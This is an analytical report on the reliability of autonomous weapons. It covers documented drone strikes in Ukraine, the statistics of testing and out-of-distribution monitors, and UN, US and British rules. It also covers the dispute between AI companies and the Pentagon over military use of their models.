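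If the account is right, the drone had no pilot, but it had less freedom than Meduza's phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. Its operators had fixed the place and the kind of object, so the software chose only among a few tanks or pumps. But nobody could call it off if people walked into its path. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

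### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have given drones far more freedom two years earlier. The claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, and New Scientist reported it in June 2026. According to a detailed retelling in OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), a unit launched ten quadcopters near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, set to fly three to five kilometres towards the front and then switch to "terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them. After launch, the unit could not control the drones and received no information from them. In another account, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* by Сизов (2026), the drones lost contact with their operator once they entered the area.

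Afterwards the unit sent human-piloted drones, which found what Kokhanovskyi described as a few dead soldiers and one truck. The unit concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit them. No footage shows the attacks. Kokhanovskyi wasn't there, and Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries didn't answer questions about the test. The Bulgarian article *Украински AI* retells the account but gives the number of dead soldiers as two instead of "a few".

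The only public account of the test is second-hand, from one businessman, and the organisers had to infer the results. On a busy front, artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed the same soldiers. Even if the quadcopters killed them, the quadcopters seem to have had almost no target profile to match. Software told to attack people, buildings and vehicles has to distinguish very little, so safety depends almost entirely on who is in the area, as it does with shelling. The inspection also couldn't show whether one of the dead had been trying to surrender.

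The test was apparently a one-off. A Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

Other Ukrainian tests are better sourced. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. Meduza reports that the tests are taking place in Russian-annexed Crimea, with AI systems that select targets independently, and that nobody has reported any deaths from them. Fedorov's statement is good evidence that the tests exist, but he gave no public figures for how the drones performed. It is also unclear how the tests fit with Ukraine's rules, which Kokhanovskyi wants changed and which the Bulgarian article says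 forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

### How much people had fixed

The table puts the cases in order, starting with the one in which people left least to the software.

| Case | What people had fixed | What they left to the software | Known attempts | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-mile guidance | The exact object | Steering | No published count | 70–80% hits, from interviews |
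| Zaporizhzhia | One petrol station and, probably, a kind of object | Which object to hit, and how to get there | About six drones in the group | One hit a wall and killed three civilians |
| Patriot in Iraq | A broad description of enemy missiles | Which radar tracks fitted it, and in automatic mode whether to fire | 11 engagements | Nine missiles stopped, two allied aircraft shot down |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | An area, and almost everything in it as a target | Whom and what to attack | Ten drones | A few soldiers and a truck, on the developer's account |

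These numbers are not enough to tell whether the results get steadily worse down the table. A reliability figure requires a count of attempts as well as errors, and only the Patriot has both. In the Patriot's case, the two governments knew where their own aircraft had been, and the RAF board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' witnesses. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia can't question the Russian operators, and nobody recorded what the quadcopters near Bakhmut attacked.

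The publicly known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The Zaporizhzhia drones became known partly because some failed to explode, leaving their computers intact for Ukrainian investigators. The attack near Bakhmut became known because a manufacturer discussed it at a conference. A drone that destroyed itself on the wrong target in an empty field would probably not appear in either kind of report. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these weapons over Zaporizhzhia since May in repeated large waves, but nobody can calculate an error rate from the three deaths without knowing how many drones Russia launched and what they hit.

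## Can testing show that a weapon will be reliable in conditions nobody foresaw?

Armies have few usable counts of combat errors, so they have to judge autonomous weapons mainly by testing them. Tests can establish an upper limit on a weapon's failure rate, but only in conditions like those tested. If 2% of the situations a weapon encounters in use are unlike anything its testers tried, they can't rule out a failure rate of 2%, however many trials they run. Engineers can add a monitor that makes the weapon hold fire when a scene looks unfamiliar, but current monitors aren't very accurate, and they can't detect when a familiar-looking scene has a new meaning. Testing is much more useful when an army wants approval to use a weapon for one narrow mission.

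### What a clean test proves

Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of attacking the wrong thing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a mistake is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon with p at 1% has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials cleanly. If a weapon does get through, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. For any number of clean trials, the 95% upper limit is the value of p that solves

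(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a weapon makes no mistakes in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a mistake support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the weapon makes one mistake, testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support the claim that the rate is below 1%.

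Engineers have long tested mechanical and electrical parts this way, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983 and applies it to safety tests of language models.

A failure rate below 1% can still be very bad. A weapon that mistook 1% of people for its target would produce 500 false matches in a town of 50,000. Testers need three million trials without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million. NIST can run that many photograph comparisons on a computer, but a live drone trial needs an aircraft, a range and people to play the civilians.

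Civil aviation has far stricter targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The best image classifiers in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) were wrong about 1% of the time, even with five guesses per picture. Aircraft makers combine tests with an analysis of how each part can fail, instead of flying three billion hours before selling a plane. That analysis is hard to do for a learned system whose developers don't know which features it relies on.

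Testers also have to report every attempt. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 trials, so even good weapons will often fail a test that allows none, and their developers will change something and try again. If they try ten versions that all have a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined how AI developers report results at or near zero, warns that a reported 0% means little without the number of trials and the rule for choosing them.

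### When the trials don't resemble the war

The trials have to be independent, and 300 flights over one village on one afternoon are not. Suppose testers fly 30 times at each of ten sites without a failure, and the result depends entirely on the site. They have effectively run ten trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, checked 20 components for a certain kind of false alarm and found none, for an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gave 54 clean results and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

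The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Let u be the share of situations in use that are unlike anything in the test. In the worst case the weapon fails in all of them, so the most that n clean trials can support is

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

With u at 2% and 3,000 clean trials, the limit is about 2.1%. Three million clean trials would lower it only to 2.0%. The weapon may do better than this in the new situations, but the test results give no reason to expect it.

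In a restricted domain, u is small, and people who know the place can estimate it. Nobody knows u in an open-ended situation, because that would require knowing how often something nobody has thought of will happen. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) makes the same objection to relying on benchmarks: "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

### Too many combinations

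Even foreseeable conditions combine in too many ways to test each combination adequately. Suppose testers list six kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, eight styles of clothing, ten types of vehicle and five enemy tactics. That makes 6 × 5 × 8 × 10 × 5 = 12,000 combinations. To support a failure rate "below 1%" for each one, they would need 300 clean trials per combination, or 3.6 million in total. At 100 live trials a day, this would take almost 99 years, and distinguishing day from night would double that.

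Testers never try every possible situation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and describes the usual shortcuts. Testers group similar situations and try one from each group, or they test every combination of values for any two or three factors at least once. Covering every pair of values in the example takes at least 80 trials, because there are 80 pairings of clothing with vehicle, and a good design probably wouldn't need many more. Testing pairs is a sensible way to find faults, but it can miss one that appears only when snow, a tarpaulin and a tractor occur together.

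Testing only some conditions from each group works only if the weapon behaves the same way throughout the group. Richard and colleagues, who studied planning software rather than weapons, imagine a system that proposes moving two military units: a maintenance unit, and the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who had grouped both moves under "reassigning a unit" might check only the maintenance unit's. Conditions can also be wrongly grouped in image recognition. Shaya's network for recognizing radar images lost much of its accuracy when the viewing angle changed by 15 degrees, and few testers would have thought of the two views as different conditions.

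Gaps in testing are more dangerous when an enemy can exploit them. If one of the 12,000 combinations defeats the weapon every time, and testers try 3,000 of them at random, they have a one in four chance of finding it. If they miss it, the weapon's average failure rate may be tiny until the enemy discovers the combination and uses it every day.

Testers can learn more from each trial by making it harder. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a bad system would fail a challenge 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, so a single pass multiplies the odds that the system is good by nine. If the failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, as they might be on ordinary tests, it would take about 4,400 passes without a failure to learn as much. For a weapon, this suggests paying a team of soldiers to try to fool it instead of flying it repeatedly past parked tanks, though the team can only try the tricks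 it thinks of.

### What simulation adds

A simulator that ran 100 scenes a second could run 3.6 million in ten hours. It could include scenes too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as a weapon flying over a crowd, and it could change only the fog from one scene to the next. Its programmers also know what every object in the scene really is. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, perhaps including shared models of the enemy, so that they stop building their own.

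Simulated tests can support a claim about real reliability only as far as the simulation has been validated against real trials. Suppose engineers restage 300 simulated scenes on a real range, and the weapon behaves the same way in every scene as it did in simulation. By the 3/n rule, they can say that simulation and reality disagree in less than 1% of such scenes. If the weapon then makes no mistakes in ten million simulated scenes, the evidence supports a real failure rate below about 1%, which 300 real trials without a failure would have supported by themselves. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults and choosing which real trials to run than for proving that a weapon has no faults left.

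Simulation deserves more trust where the physics is well understood, as with a drone's flight path or how large a truck appears from 400 metres. People are much harder to simulate. For example, a simulation will include a farmer digging beside the road at night to irrigate a field only if a programmer has thought of it. CNAS also warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not reflect how well it does in operations.

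### Monitors that make the weapon hold fire

Testers can't list every unfamiliar situation, but software might be able to detect one when it arises. Hodge and colleagues describe this as checking that a system is still inside its operational design domain, since its safety guarantees don't hold outside it. In outline, the software compares each new picture with those used to train the weapon's neural network. Just before the network classifies an object, it summarises the picture as a list of numbers. Engineers record these lists for the training pictures. In use, the software measures how far each new list is from the recorded ones, and the weapon holds fire if the distance exceeds a threshold.

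Almansour and Tonguz tested six monitors that check one photograph at a time, using the unfamiliar aerial photographs that had lowered their network's accuracy. The best monitor could tell a random unfamiliar photograph from a random familiar one 77% of the time, and the worst 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. When each monitor was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 83 to 88% of the other. Almansour and Tonguz don't specify which group was which, so the monitors either flagged most familiar photographs or missed most unfamiliar ones.

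The test was hard in that the unfamiliar photographs showed the same kinds of scene as the familiar ones. The network still classified 84% of them correctly, so the monitor often did no harm by letting one through. A monitor might do better with stranger pictures, but a weapon's most dangerous mistakes may well involve objects that look only slightly different from its targets.

Monitors that check a batch of pictures together did better. They compare 16, 32 or 64 recent pictures with the training set, and their accuracy generally improved as the batch grew, though one method was already reliable with 16. But collecting a batch takes time. At 8.5 pictures a second, the speed of the best aerial detector in Tsourveloudis's test, collecting 64 takes about 7.5 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers about 226 metres. Checking a batch can also reveal that the surroundings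 are unfamiliar without revealing that a particular vehicle is unfamiliar.

Newer and more capable models alone may not solve this. Rabanser and colleagues tested how 15 language models released over 24 months carried out tasks with software tools. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only a little. They thought predictability was one of the two areas most in need of work. It covers how well a model's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. The tests used office-type tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about weapons.

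A better monitor still couldn't detect a change that doesn't affect what the sensors show, as when fighters start using farmers' pickup trucks. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists a change in the "context for lethal force" after launch among the possible causes of failure, separately from a change in the environment. A ceasefire would be an example. If two armies agree to one while a drone is in the air, the tanks below still look as they did in training, and only a message from outside could stop the attack.

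### How often can a weapon hold fire and still be useful?

A more sensitive monitor prevents more mistaken attacks but also blocks more correct ones. Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 scenes, 100 of them unfamiliar, and an army can choose between two monitor settings with error rates roughly like those in Almansour and Tonguz's results. The setting that favors catching unfamiliar scenes wrongly flags 85% of the familiar ones, or 765 scenes, while the setting that favors passing familiar scenes misses 85% of the unfamiliar ones, or 85 scenes.

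| Setting | Familiar scenes where it may fire | Unfamiliar scenes where it may fire | Unfamiliar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepts 95% of familiar scenes | 855 | 85 | 9% |
| Stops 95% of unfamiliar scenes | 135 | 5 | 3.6% |

The lenient setting hardly helps. The strict setting removes nearly all the unfamiliar scenes, but it makes the weapon hold fire 86% of the time, mostly in familiar places.

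Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that armies acting in good faith will choose cautious settings and accept more missed targets. Accepting misses is easier on some missions than on others. A drone looking for parked artillery can try again the next day, but a ship may be sunk if its gun doesn't fire at an incoming missile in time. Soldiers who depend on a weapon that usually doesn't fire will also be tempted to loosen its settings. And an enemy who knows about the monitor could weld odd shapes onto its tanks to make them look unfamiliar.

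A weapon that never fires will pass any test that counts only wrongful attacks. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* notes that developers may already have tuned their software to pass, and considers requiring them to declare its settings in advance. Testers should also report how many real targets the weapon attacked at the settings used to count wrongful attacks, and the army should keep those settings in the field.

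### Weapons that keep learning

The 3/n bound applies only to the weapon as tested. If the software keeps adjusting its weights after deployment, the failure rate could rise or fall. In an Australian Strategic Policy Institute article, republished by Homeland Security News Wire as *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej points out that an enemy can also use camouflage and deception to distort what such a weapon learns. An army can't reliably correct what the weapon has learned if it usually can't find out whether a strike was right.

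A 2016 article on a University of Oxford blog already argued that nobody could adequately test learning weapons because they constantly change. It contrasted them with missiles that search for a match to a preloaded picture of one target. Wood's defence of opaque AI does not cover systems that learn in the field. He cites legal scholars who think such learning calls for a far more stringent review but don't regard it as automatically unlawful.

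A system can also change without a software update. One of the planning systems that Richard and colleagues imagine keeps a picture of ships at sea, including its own uncertain inferences, from one officer's watch to the next, and those inferences affect what it does later. Because the official record lists no change, nothing prompts anyone to test the system again. A drone that stored which vehicles it had classified as hostile last week would have the same problem.

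Armies can freeze the software between updates and repeat the tests after each one, but 3,000 trials per update is a lot if the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks. Frozen software also becomes less accurate as the enemy changes. Armies therefore have to choose between using an update before repeating the tests and keeping software whose training is out of date. If they keep the software frozen, they at least know that the test results apply to the version in use, and they can shorten the period for which they trust those results.

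### Soldiers, dogs and narrow approvals

Wood defends testing by pointing out that armies already send out soldiers and dogs without knowing what they will do in every situation. He accepts that no training can cover every scenario from every angle in all weathers. He also discusses Arthur Holland Michel's example of a drone mapping unknown tunnels. Nobody can say in advance exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood answers that the same is true of a soldier, and that what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular thing. He adds that a combat dog's handler can usually predict its behaviour without knowing what is in its mind.

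This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it works better for supervised weapons than for unsupervised ones, because a dog's handler is usually near enough to call it back. People also have long experience of how other people react to surprises, which is partly why no army puts a recruit through 3,000 trials, but nobody has comparable experience with a drone whose software is six months old.

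Wood wants people to train closely with the system they will use. He cites the US cruiser Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He attributes the mistake to failures of teamwork, including too much confidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface. Tests of the software without the crew might not have revealed either problem.

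The stronger part of the defence is that an army doesn't need to show that a weapon is reliable everywhere. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support broad claims about how the systems they studied will behave, but that claims about a bounded mission are achievable as the methods mature. They borrow the idea from the operational design domains of self-driving cars. Where evidence is missing, they propose that someone take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty and set conditions under which the approval expires.

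In the earlier example, suppose the army asks only to attack vehicles in one evacuated desert valley, in two kinds of weather. Testers no longer need to vary terrain or clothing, which leaves 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 combinations. At 300 trials each, they would need 30,000 trials, which would take 300 days at 100 a day. That is still a large programme but feasible, and simulation could help them decide where to start.

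Wood's examples suggest which missions might qualify. They include strikes with radar-homing missiles, gun defence against incoming missiles, munition attacks on armoured vehicles, and dogfights between jets. All have targets with clear sensor signatures, but each approval would still need conditions. Someone has to check for civilian transmitters before launching a radar-homing missile, and missile defence needs a dependable way to identify friendly aircraft, which the Patriot crews in Iraq lacked. Wood thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely in air combat. That seems right over a closed battle zone but too optimistic near an airline route, as the Vincennes case suggests.

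Hunting insurgents by their conduct doesn't qualify, because evacuating the civilians would change the task. Even in the desert valley, the approval depends on someone confirming before each launch that the valley is still empty. If families have started to return, the army needs a new approval, although the weapon hasn't changed.

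## Which limits on use do governments and AI companies set?

Limits on where and when armies may use an autonomous weapon, and against which targets, can keep it out of situations its targeting criteria don't cover. The United States requires some of these limits for its own forces, and the ICRC wants every state to accept stricter ones. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons imposes such limits yet. Other rules require tests or human approval, which help only if the people involved know what situations the weapon will face. AI companies' terms affect which models go into weapons, but not where armies send those weapons.

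### Limits on target, place and time

UN experts said in a 2023 report that states should limit a weapon's types of target and the duration and scope of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS kept these limits and added one on the number of engagements. It also restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The July 2026 draft report no longer included that restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

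That restriction would have ruled out the Russian attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, since propane tanks aren't military by nature. It would also rule out strikes on pickup trucks that fighters have borrowed. In both cases the danger is that the software correctly identifies the type of object it was programmed to find, but the object is civilian.

The restriction does much less to prevent misclassification. A weapon built to attack tanks may still hit a bulldozer, just as a British jet matched the Patriot's criteria for enemy missiles.

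Limits on area and time reduce both kinds of error because the weapon encounters fewer things. They are also fairly easy to build in. A timer can switch a weapon off after ten minutes, even if an enemy has jammed every radio link, and a navigation system can keep the weapon inside a boundary as long as it can determine its position. A rule that no civilians may be present is harder to build in because the weapon would have to detect them. Commanders therefore have to use place and time as substitutes, for example by picking a valley that was empty that morning and a period short enough that it will probably stay empty.

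How large an area the limit allows also matters. Under the search-area condition, a robot that attacks 1% of the civilians it meets can search an area 100 times a shell's blast area without being more dangerous than the shell. An order to "limit" the area would also permit a search of 10,000 times the blast area, in which the robot would harm about 100 times as many people as the shell. A useful rule would therefore tie the permitted area to the weapon's tested error rate and the number of people living there.

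### Should states ban weapons that target people?

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. The second ban would cover any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that otherwise has a target profile representing a person.

Besides the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are out of the fight, the ICRC raises two concerns that have little to do with how well the software works on a given mission. Police and other security forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain them, and the ICRC expects some users to modify or misuse them, as has happened with other weapons. The UN human rights office shares the concern about armed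 groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

This ban does very well at keeping weapons out of situations their criteria don't cover. Nobody can list in advance all the conduct that makes a person a lawful target, and the ban removes the need to try. Inspectors can also check compliance easily, because any target profile for people in the code is a breach.

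But the ICRC's proposed ban would also forbid missions on which the weapon may be no worse than the alternative. It would outlaw both Wood's trench robot and his headquarters quadcopter, while an army could still shell the trench and bomb the headquarters. The case for the ban therefore depends less on those missions than on what happens once thousands of such weapons exist and their users are less careful than Wood assumes. The history of landmines supports the ICRC on this point, though it is only one precedent.

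The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to assess because its effect depends on who has the burden of proof. In an open-ended situation, nobody knows how often the weapon will meet something its testers never tried, so neither the army nor its critics can usually prove their case. The ban will therefore usually keep the weapon out of use if the army has to show that it can foresee the effects, but allow it if critics have to show that the army can't.

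### What the UN experts adopted in September

All 128 parties to the convention, including Russia and the United States, accepted the expert group's 2026 text, but it isn't binding. Its official date is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock.

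A few hours before adoption, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, he put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it "is capable of", not on what its designers intended. A particular enemy formation picked out by planners is a "specific group of targets", and a weapon limited to it apparently falls outside the description. A weapon falls inside if planners give it a class of target, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to attack.

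This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't quite match the reliability problem, because a weapon sent after a particular formation may still have to find it an hour later on a road full of refugees. In that case, it needs limits on where it searches as much as a weapon looking for any tank does.

The treatment of predictability changed several times. In January, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported a complaint that the draft was missing previously agreed language on predictability and reliability. The language was back by July. In August, the ICRC noted that paragraph 39 required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called these requirements essential to meaningful human control. On the next-to-last day, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations didn't think the terms were agreed in the law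 of war or had a shared meaning. He tried adding definitions, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), but Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text doesn't mention any of the four requirements.

According to his summary to a later meeting, they were replaced by a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). This may preserve much of the predictability requirement, since a user can hardly understand a weapon's effects in a town without some idea of what it will do there. It doesn't preserve the reliability requirement, since a radar-homing missile is easy to understand but can still hit a civilian transmitter.

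Human Rights Watch says states also cut references to design and development from the text, and it blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The cut matters more for learned systems than for older weapons, because developers settle much of a learned system's targeting rule when they choose its training examples, before any commander sees it. A commander won't know to keep such a weapon out of farmland unless someone has told him that it mistakes tractors for tanks.

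The text still requires human judgement and control, and restricts weapons that can't comply with the law of war. States disagree about how much this adds to existing obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that its references to human control don't mean constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so it also reserved its position on whether the text reflects rules that bind all states. A government that wanted to use a weapon in a situation its targeting criteria don't cover could probably argue that the text permits it.

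### Two more years of talks

In November, the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with these elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language reports of the mandate also use "elaborate".

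The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (Anews). Austria had argued in September that another round of deliberation would settle nothing and that a negotiating mandate was needed.

Support for a treaty is broad, but the number of states counted depends on what they were supporting. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that, in the ICRC's description, called for negotiating an instrument. In November, around 100 states supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

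Russia's delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how humans control them. At the November conference, diplomats accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report drawing on the Guardian. The diplomats said the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept.

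The United States also opposes binding rules and, like Russia, prefers national guidelines. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says it sought flexibility in the September talks on how people exercise judgement. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, written before the final deal, says the United States wanted to spread any negotiations over five years, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted one year.

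A treaty without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons. But states banned cluster munitions in 2008 through a separate treaty outside the convention, and many of them may consider doing the same for autonomous weapons if they agree only on guidelines in the next two years.

### The US directive

The Pentagon first issued its rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The 2023 revision remained its main policy on these weapons in 2026, and Horowitz and Kahn were still citing it for the Pentagon's definition in October.

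The best-known requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each strike, since the judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to launch. A US government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the kind of fighting. The requirement is therefore a weak limit, because a commander can exercise careful judgement and still send a weapon into a town.

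The testing requirements are stronger. Developers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and tries to defeat it. They also have to show that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or request further input from an operator. Horowitz and Kahn also emphasize testing and say that a weapon must be proven effective before it is used.

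This rule comes closer than any other now in force for a major military power to keeping weapons where their targeting criteria apply. But a weapon can check the time and its location much more easily than it can check whether its surroundings still resemble its test conditions. It will stop at the edge of the valley, but it won't stop because families have returned there. The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. An army could meet it with 300 trials without a failure or with 30,000, which would justify very different missions.

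Developers must retest a weapon if its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning. This rule, unlike the usual statistical guarantees, covers software that keeps learning in the field. Strictly applied, it would make such software almost impossible to use in war, because developers would have to retest it every time it learned something.

Senior officials then review the weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The undersecretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the undersecretary for acquisition the second time. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons.

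Waivers may matter most when a war starts somewhere nobody planned for, because the need is urgent then and the battlefield is least likely to resemble the test conditions, as happened with the Patriot in Iraq.

### Must a human pick every target?

A stricter rule would have people always choose the target, as Britain has required. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British defence officials were considering lifting this requirement. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Semafor also mentions a practical reason for such changes, which is that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off their pilots.

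The table compares this rule with the ICRC's proposal and the US directive on four missions, assuming that the attack is otherwise lawful.

| Mission | ICRC's proposal | US directive | Humans pick every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack any tank in an evacuated desert | Allowed, with limits | Allowed after tests and review | Forbidden |
| Attack a truck that fighters are using | Forbidden | Allowed after tests and review | Allowed if someone picks the truck |
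| Find one described man in a crowded town | Probably forbidden | Allowed, perhaps without senior review | Allowed |
| Attack people who seem to be laying bombs | Forbidden | Allowed if reviewers accept the evidence | Forbidden unless someone picks each person |

The British rule is too strict in the desert, where the weapon's criteria cover nearly everything it will meet, and too lenient in a crowded town. If people have chosen a particular man as the target, the rule is satisfied, even though most of the software's matches in the crowd may be wrong. The US directive has a similar gap, because it treats a weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator as semi-autonomous. A rule about who chooses the target doesn't limit how many other people the software has to distinguish from that target.

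The rule matters a lot, though, when targets are identified by their behaviour. Someone has to look at the man digging beside the road before the weapon fires, and can decide to send a bomb-disposal team instead. The protection depends on how carefully that person looks, and some officers' accounts of Lavender describe cursory checks. Dropping the rule for tanks in open country would therefore be a much smaller step than dropping it for people, and Britain could do the first without the second.

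### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

AI companies can also limit the use of autonomous weapons by restricting the military's access to their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give the US military unrestricted access, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the department.

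Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability rather than principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Anthropic had also reportedly pitched for a $100 million Pentagon prize for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms.

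Amodei's claim seems right for general-purpose models. Transformer compares them with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had years of driving data and rigorous tests behind them and still work only in carefully mapped places. Nobody has gathered comparable data or run comparable tests for a frontier model in combat. Good scores on everyday photographs would be weak evidence of reliability there, since small vision-language models performed unevenly on unfamiliar streets.

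It is less clear how many weapons the claim affects. Horowitz and Kahn argue that software on board a weapon needs a narrow, well-bounded function, and that nobody has yet shown what a large language model would add. Such a model would also greatly increase the testing needed. On this view, engineers have reasons to leave these models out regardless of what AI companies allow. Drones of the kind flying in Ukraine can recognise targets with a small vision model on a cheap computer, so a refusal by Anthropic doesn't affect them.

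The two sides also meant different things by autonomy, which Horowitz and Kahn think partly caused the rupture. Amodei referred to "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon systems", covers some weapons from the 1980s.

OpenAI's terms forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company says it will enforce this by running its models only in data centres, not on weapons, since a weapon that depends on a distant computer stops working when the link fails. This probably keeps its models from making the final choice of target on a jammed battlefield, but they could still influence earlier choices. A model in a data centre could rank suspects or propose targets, and a simpler program on the drone could make the final choice. Transformer cites reporting by the Atlantic that Anthropic rejected the distinction between running models in data centres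 and running them on weapons for roughly this reason.

OpenAI also requires human approval of high-stakes decisions, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, so OpenAI's condition adds almost nothing to the Pentagon's existing rules. OpenAI planned to use classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, to monitor compliance, but a source familiar with the negotiations told the Verge that they couldn't establish whether a person had reviewed a strike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions.

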